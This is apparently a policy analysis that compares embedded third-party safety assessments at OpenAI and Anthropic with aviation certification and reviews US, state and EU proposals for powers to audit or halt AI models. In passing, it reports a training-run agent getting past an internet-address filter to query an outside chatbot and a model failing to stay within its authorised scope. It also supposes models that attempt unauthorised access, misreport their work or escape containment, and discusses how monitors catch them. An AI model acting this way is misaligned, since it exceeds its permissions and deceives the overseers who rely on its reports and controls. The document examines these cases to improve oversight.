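
Each of OpenAI's agreements fixes the subject in advance, but the assessors have some freedom within it. In METR's case, OpenAI selected the run, but METR can decide which behaviour to look for and change its experiments as it learns more. It can sample the run's checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is smaller than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that experimenters doing such work should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

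Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful clause for when an assessment changes direction. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In its final report, Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI has to consider how a refusal will look.

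Money is less of a problem in these agreements than in ordinary private auditing. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR does accept free tokens for the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A nonprofit that relied on such gifts could be hurt by offending the company that gives them.

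Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A shared fund to pay for computing would make such dependence easier to avoid.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help with interpretability may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an authority should not count it as an audit, because Goodfire would be judging models it had helped to improve.

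Both companies also choose their assessors. OpenAI reviews the individual members of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but a company could misuse them to exclude a known critic. It should therefore have to explain any refusal to the assessor in writing.

### What the assessors can publish

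METR published two assessments of Anthropic's work in the weeks after the October announcement. Neither was a result of the third tier, though the timing makes them easy to mistake for its first results. The table compares their terms with those of the third tier.

| Work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 20 October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal August risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
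| Assessment of 5 November, on the speed of AI research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Assessments under the third tier | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Redact narrowly defined categories, with no veto |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single document for the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new tiers. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions when it reviewed their draft. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the thezvi blog, summarises the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

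A veto can mislead readers even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them critical, and blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees eight reviews, only one of them critical. Each published review may be honest, but together they make the company look much better than all ten would. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it has allowed serious criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported, partly because the argument relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

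The November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper. It drew on interviews and on data about training runs, computing power and internal models' benchmark scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

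METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the project began well before the embedded evaluators did and is separate from them. Anthropic could therefore redact much more than the narrow categories it had announced for the third tier three weeks earlier.

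Readers can still examine some of the reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. An outside statistician could investigate both explanations.

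But outsiders cannot check METR's more worrying conclusion, that it found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information, so an outsider with less information could easily misjudge them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

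McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic judged for itself what was too dangerous to publish while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A referee with access to the unredacted text and no stake in the company could have made the same decision more credibly.

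The two reports also show that the number of redactions is a poor measure of how good an agreement is. The report written under the weaker terms had none, probably because the reviewers had seen only one document and had little to reveal. Assessors who see more will usually have to leave more out. The third tier will not be properly tested until METR wants to publish something like the bottleneck analysis and Anthropic has to decide whether its narrow categories cover it.

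OpenAI's agreements raise the same problem. Apollo and Transluce can both write their own conclusions and explain how redactions affected them. But Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one and outsiders can't test these models themselves.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Von Arx objected similarly to all four agreements, arguing that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would struggle to do the job. thezvi welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign and the assessors are credible, but concluded that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. He also observed that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord of September without mentioning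 the promise.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter to key safety claims. OpenAI also intends to follow Transluce's pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

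Starting with a short pilot is reasonable, because an outsider with full access to a frontier company could leak or lose valuable secrets, and a pilot lets both sides test their security. But security concerns explain a narrow first phase better than they explain the rule about conversations with staff, since a confidentiality agreement would protect most of the same secrets. Anthropic's terms for METR also show that broader access was possible a month earlier.

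The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In November he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not hired for one specific job.

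In its answer to NPR, OpenAI defended the access terms but did not explain why it dismissed the three. Korbak's view of the agreements is well informed because he did this work inside the company, but he also has a grievance against it. The order of events doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for supporting outside access. Whatever the reason, assessors lost a contact who knew the systems and whom they had worked with before. An access agreement could require the company to tell assessors when such a person leaves and to let them hold a private exit interview with that person.

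### Access as a condition of approval

The FAA and EASA can demand to see an aviation company's evidence, and a company that refuses doesn't get its certificate. An AI company that refuses an assessor's request risks an unfavourable paragraph in a report, but it can still train, use and release the model.

This difference also explains why redactions are so much more contentious in AI than in aviation. Aviation companies also keep most of their internal data private, but that is tolerable because the authority that decides whether the aircraft may fly has the right to see the evidence. In AI, outsiders who might want to act on an assessment, such as legislators, customers and investors, normally get only the redacted version.

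One clause in Transluce's agreement comes closer to the aviation model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access. The committee can therefore read the results that Transluce cannot publish about internal models. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the agreement does not require OpenAI to delay any training run until the committee gives its opinion.

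Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but bank inspectors report to a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR reports to the public and is there because Anthropic invited it.

A legal right of access would not be enough without a duty to disclose. The FAA had a right of access to Boeing, but its officials didn't know what to ask about MCAS. An access agreement should require the company to volunteer anything that could change the assessors' conclusions. OpenAI has committed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but this is a weaker duty because it applies only within the agreed scope.

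### A checklist for access agreements

The questions below cover the main ways a company can limit an assessment. The Anthropic column describes METR's third-tier access, and the OpenAI column describes the four November agreements.

| Question | A good answer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models and records can assessors examine? | All of them, apart from listed exceptions | Roughly what its risk assessment teams see, with three excluded categories | Selected models, runs and records |
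| Who chooses the subject? | The assessors, who can change it | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Each agreement fixes it; METR sets priorities within one run |
| Which employees can they question? | Anyone, in private | Staff have encouragement to share information | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who pays? | Nobody with a stake in the result | METR takes no fee but accepts free tokens | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
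| Can the company block publication? | No | No | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What can it redact? | Narrow categories, with an outside referee | Narrow categories | Confidential information |
| What can assessors do about a refusal? | Appeal to someone outside the company | Object in public to redactions | Transluce: appeal to executives and a board committee, and publish the refusal |
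| What must wait for the assessors' report? | The decision it concerns | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic's terms are better on most of these questions, especially range and staff, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a clearer route for appeals. These are only the announced terms, though, and a company can follow generous terms grudgingly or interpret a narrow category of redactions broadly.

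A bad answer to an early question can make a good answer to a later one worthless, so the answers should not just be added up. For example, the right to publish everything is of little use to assessors who have seen nothing important. One way to test an agreement as a whole is to imagine that, in their final week, the assessors suspect a problem in a model the agreement doesn't name. METR's team at Anthropic could probably start investigating that afternoon. Apollo's team at OpenAI would have to ask for permission, and might have to publish a report saying that it never found out whether the problem was real.

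### Whether six people are enough

Six assessors can't read everything that a frontier company produces. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records for cases similar to three cybersecurity incidents that came to light in July. The widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. At one minute per transcript, six assessors working eight hours a day for 220 days a year would need about 760 years to read them all. A first automatic scan reduced the number to 9.2 million, which would still take them more than 14 years.

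Anthropic had Claude review those 9.2 million, and assessors also depend on AI for such work. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. They acknowledged, as quoted in Mother Jones, that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was significantly worse than a person's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Assessors could use planted cases to measure how much the agents miss.

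But an auditor's job is to test particular claims, and a small team can do that. METR's November assessment took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or a little over six months of one person's work, and answered one large question with a wide margin of uncertainty. Apollo's six people have four months to test four claims, which comes to six months of one person's work for each. That is a realistic amount of time if OpenAI supplies the evidence promptly, but waiting a month for permissions would use up a quarter of it.

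By the same measure, six full-time assessors could answer about eleven such questions a year. That would cover the main decisions in a project like the hypothetical 190-day run, but not every model in a company that trains many at once. Stein and colleagues' estimate of up to a dozen auditors for a single threat also suggests six is too few for a whole company. An authority should expect the team to choose its questions carefully and to say which ones it left out.

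A small team can also lead a company to find problems itself, because employees who expect an outsider to read their records have a reason to check whether those records are complete. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that it should have included. Staff found that set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Aviation companies do similar work when they assess themselves before a stage audit.

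More staff would help METR at Anthropic, where the team is allowed to look at most things but doesn't have time to. Extra staff would help Apollo much less until OpenAI widens the agreement, because even a team of sixty would be confined to the same claims, models and periods. A company that wants to show good faith should therefore broaden access first, then let the assessors bring in more people when they find something that needs them.

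## Deciding who can refuse approval and when to audit again

The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report a serious problem, but neither company has to stop work as a result. An adverse finding has more force in aviation, because an airliner may not enter service until the authority has approved its design. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to create a similar power over AI, but none had passed.

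### Why an aviation finding has force

The FAA rarely needs to refuse a certificate outright because it can leave a finding open, and the manufacturer can't deliver aircraft until it has resolved the finding. The manufacturer loses money while it waits, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault. The aircraft also stays on the ground if the evidence is unclear.

The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already approved. It grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and kept it grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. But most other countries had grounded it before the FAA did, so an authority that can stop something may still be slow to do so.

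A change to an approved design can require another review. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's reliability, handling or other qualities that matter for safety. Every other change is major and needs closer scrutiny. For software, the company supports its classification with a change impact analysis. Engineers follow the traceability links from the altered code to the functions that share its data, memory or processor time, and list the tests to repeat.

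Suppose a team fixes an autopilot that disengages after eleven missed readings instead of ten. They can probably limit the new tests to that function and its timing. If they also let the autopilot move the stabiliser further, they have to reopen the safety assessment, because a failure could now do more damage.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. It has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. The financial thresholds cover the previous three years.

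| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register with the Commerce Department; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; report regularly on the risks of internal use |
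| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass by complying with a weak one. The licensed organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours stays the same however useful the aircraft is.

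The bill gives these verifiers better terms than OpenAI gave its assessors in November. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and they would report to the government and the company at the same time. But the company would choose its own verifier. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this system because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, another supporter, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government removed those whose work failed.

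The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. But they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for leniency would be losing their licence, possibly years later.

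### What happens after an adverse finding

If a verifier reports that a company's monitoring is inadequate, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether this is enough, and the company must send that opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original report. The procedure does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

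The bill's penalties for very large developers, up to $1 million a day, cover such things as refusing access or failing to respond, but not failing to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The bill does tell the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close part of this gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would be much closer to an open finding in aviation.

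Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model by issuing an emergency order that suspends or restricts its development, release or internal use. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by switching to another model fine-tuned from the same weights. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

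The Secretary can issue a provisional order quickly, and without a hearing if the danger is urgent enough. It lasts at most 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

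The Secretary can use these strong powers only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If an agent escaped its test environment and broke into one company, that might not meet the definition, even though it would be good evidence that the containment doesn't work. By contrast, the FAA can hold up an aircraft over an unresolved fault without showing that a crash is imminent.

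The size of the penalties also matters. A company at the bottom of the highest tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take 22% of its revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the same fine would take 0.7%. The larger company could treat the fine as a fee for keeping a verifier out, at least until a court ordered it to comply.

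### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would also override, or pre-empt, state law, so states could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' June discussion draft would have ended pre-emption after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July bill sets no end date for pre-emption.

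Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's objection that even "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states. Trahan's November revisions would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. If a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but gave auditors less access, it would not be obvious which law protected people more.

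In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Trahan had still not released the full text of her revisions by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers but that their plans for AI remain unclear. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

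### Other ways to give someone the power

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to do the testing itself. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release.

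This is closer to aviation's approval than the FRONTIER Act is, because release depends on the result. But the review comes after training and doesn't cover internal use. The company may also release the model if the government misses its deadline, so a shortage of reviewers would weaken the law. If the NSA could review eight models in 60 days and received ten, companies could release two without review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, by comparison, sets up only voluntary access for up to 30 days and rules out mandatory licensing.

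Senators have also discussed a power to refuse approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block models and override state laws. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying Reuters and Politico, describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model. A judge would be a useful check on political misuse, but would need technical help and might be too slow to stop an escaped agent. The FRONTIER Act puts the order before court review, which suits an emergency better.

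Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go furthest. According to Broadband Breakfast, companies would need a federal charter and would have to renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires annual independent audits from 2028 but does not require approval. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the frontier laws in California and New York have no such audit requirement. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its safeguards, so they will examine internal use only as far as those safeguards cover it.

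Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of them. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that failed could still have released its model, but without that defence.

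The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, have the model withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly depend on the model being on the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a company trains and keeps for itself.

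The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor may be able to persuade a company's board but can't overrule it.

| Scheme | Does it reach training? | Does it reach internal use? | What an adverse finding stops |
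|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | Yes | Nothing by itself; an emergency order can stop all three activities |
| Gottheimer's bill | No, though reviewers see training information | No | Release, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only through the company's safeguards | Only through the company's safeguards | Nothing by itself |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Only if a company seeks certification | Only if a company seeks certification | Certification, but not release |
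| California AB 1405, as introduced | No | No | Nothing; it concerns auditors |
| EU AI Act | Notice of large runs, but no approval | Mostly for models also on the market | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord | If the company's controls cover it | If the company's controls cover it | Nothing, unless the company agrees |

### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated settings in which a model attempts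 tasks during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

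These pauses show that a company can act on worrying evidence without an order, and that stopping is technically feasible because the company can resume from a saved checkpoint. But each company decided for itself when the evidence was worrying enough, how much work to stop and what would justify a restart. A company that decides not to release a model is also still free to use it internally.

Anthropic had meanwhile dropped its policy commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

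A reasonable argument for the change is that if only the most cautious company stops, its rivals move ahead and less careful developers may end up in the lead. The same argument supports giving someone outside the companies the power to refuse approval, because a rule that applied to every leading developer would put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage.

### When an updated model needs another audit

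Reviewing every version from the beginning would not work for a model that changes every month. If each review took 30 days, reviewers would never finish, and if they also used a 30-day extension, they would be reviewing two versions at once. Companies would probably combine small updates into fewer large ones, which would delay useful fixes and make it harder to find the cause of a new fault.

The alternative is to decide which earlier findings a change could invalidate, as aviation does. New training still requires broad tests, because it could change any behaviour. The company can usually analyse changes to tools, permissions and filters more precisely, because these are ordinary software.

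| Change | Finding that may no longer hold | What to do before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Any finding about the model's behaviour | Run the full set of automatic tests; call the auditors back if a result crosses a limit or the rewards have changed |
| New tools or permissions | The containment works | Test the containment again, with the new connection in place |
| Wider access | The remaining risk is acceptable | Recalculate how often failures will occur; test for misuse by the new users |
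| Replaced or weakened safeguards | Monitoring will catch violations | Run planted violations past the new safeguard |
| Emergency tightening of a safeguard | Usually none | Make the change at once and tell the authority within two days |

To decide whether new training requires another audit, the company should compare the model with the last version that auditors approved, not with last month's version. Suppose the approved model misreports its work in 40 out of 10,000 tasks, each monthly update raises the rate by 10%, and an increase of 25% triggers an audit. Monthly comparisons will never trigger one, even though the rate will more than triple in a year. Comparing with the approved version will trigger an audit after three updates, when the rate is 33% higher.

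At these rates, the company would need about 40,000 tasks, not 10,000, to tell a 25% rise from chance.

Wider access can require a new decision even when the model hasn't changed. In the hypothetical 190-day project, a model at the plan's limit would attempt unauthorised access about once a day while 500 employees used it. If 50,000 customers each used it as often as the employees did, it would make about 100 attempts a day. The finding about the rate may still be correct, but the authority accepted the risk of one attempt a day, not 100. Some of the new users may also be trying to make the model misbehave.

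Suppose the company replaces a monitor that blocks 99% of these attempts with a cheaper one that blocks 95%. The number that get through each day rises from one to five. Describing this as a loss of four percentage points would make it look much less important than it is.

The FRONTIER Act leaves some of these triggers unclear. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, and gives examples such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. A month of further training might not count if the company offered the result to the same users in the same way, unless officials treated it as a new model. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write more precise criteria. Verifiers have a broader duty to report within seven days if they determine that new information or a material change has invalidated an earlier finding.

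Someone also has to classify each change, and an AI company would have the same incentive to call a change minor as Boeing had with MCAS. The company could classify changes first, as long as the authority saw the complete list and checked a random sample. Any change to permissions, graders or monitoring should go to the authority automatically.

In a workable monthly cycle, the company would freeze the new version on day 1, finish its automatic tests by day 4 and send the authority the results, along with its classification of the change as minor or major. If the authority did not object to a minor change by day 10, the company could release the update. A major change would need explicit approval. Users would keep the last approved version in the meantime, so refusing an update would not shut down the service unless the old version was dangerous.

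### Delay, cost and competition

A model held back for 60 days can't help doctors, programmers or people defending networks during that time. But Gottheimer's basic 30 days falls between two delays that companies have already accepted, OpenAI's two-week pause in August and Anthropic's reported six-week delay to new pre-training. An authority can shorten the wait by reviewing evidence while training continues. The full 60 days would be harder to justify for a routine update, so the size of the review should depend on the change.

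Industry groups also object to the expense. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate does not measure the cost of audits.

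The direct cost of audits looks small beside the cost of training. A company in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development. A $5 million audit, which is in the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their third level of assurance, would add at most about 0.15% to that. The engineers' time and any delay to a release would probably cost the company more than the auditors' fees.

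Smaller companies could still suffer, since an audit costs about the same regardless of a company's revenue. Schruers argues that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. The bill's sponsors reply, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, that their requirements vary with the size of the developer. A company that has spent $1 billion over three years would pay about 0.3% of its annual development budget for a $1 million audit, and smaller companies would not need an audit.

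The tiers address the objection about fees better than they address the worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast. That may have made the laws more practical, but legislators should also hear from small developers and from people who don't sell AI. Exempting small companies is also risky, because more efficient training methods could produce dangerous abilities with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it.

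Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. An American order can't stop a company in China from training a model, and a long pause at home could let that company catch up. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in foreign commerce, but officials would have little practical power over one with no business in the United States. Gottheimer answers that the aim is to "win the race the right way", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

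Foreign competition is a weaker objection to a short review than to an open-ended halt. A month's delay is unlikely to decide the race, and a model that attacks outside systems or leaks its weights doesn't help the country that built it. A year's halt is more likely to affect the race. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but he accepts that parts of his plan need coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Aviation has had decades to build such cooperation, and an airliner from any country still needs approval from the authorities where airlines want to register it. People can download AI weights across borders, so a regulator that refuses a foreign model may be able to keep it out of official use and commercial services, but not off private computers.
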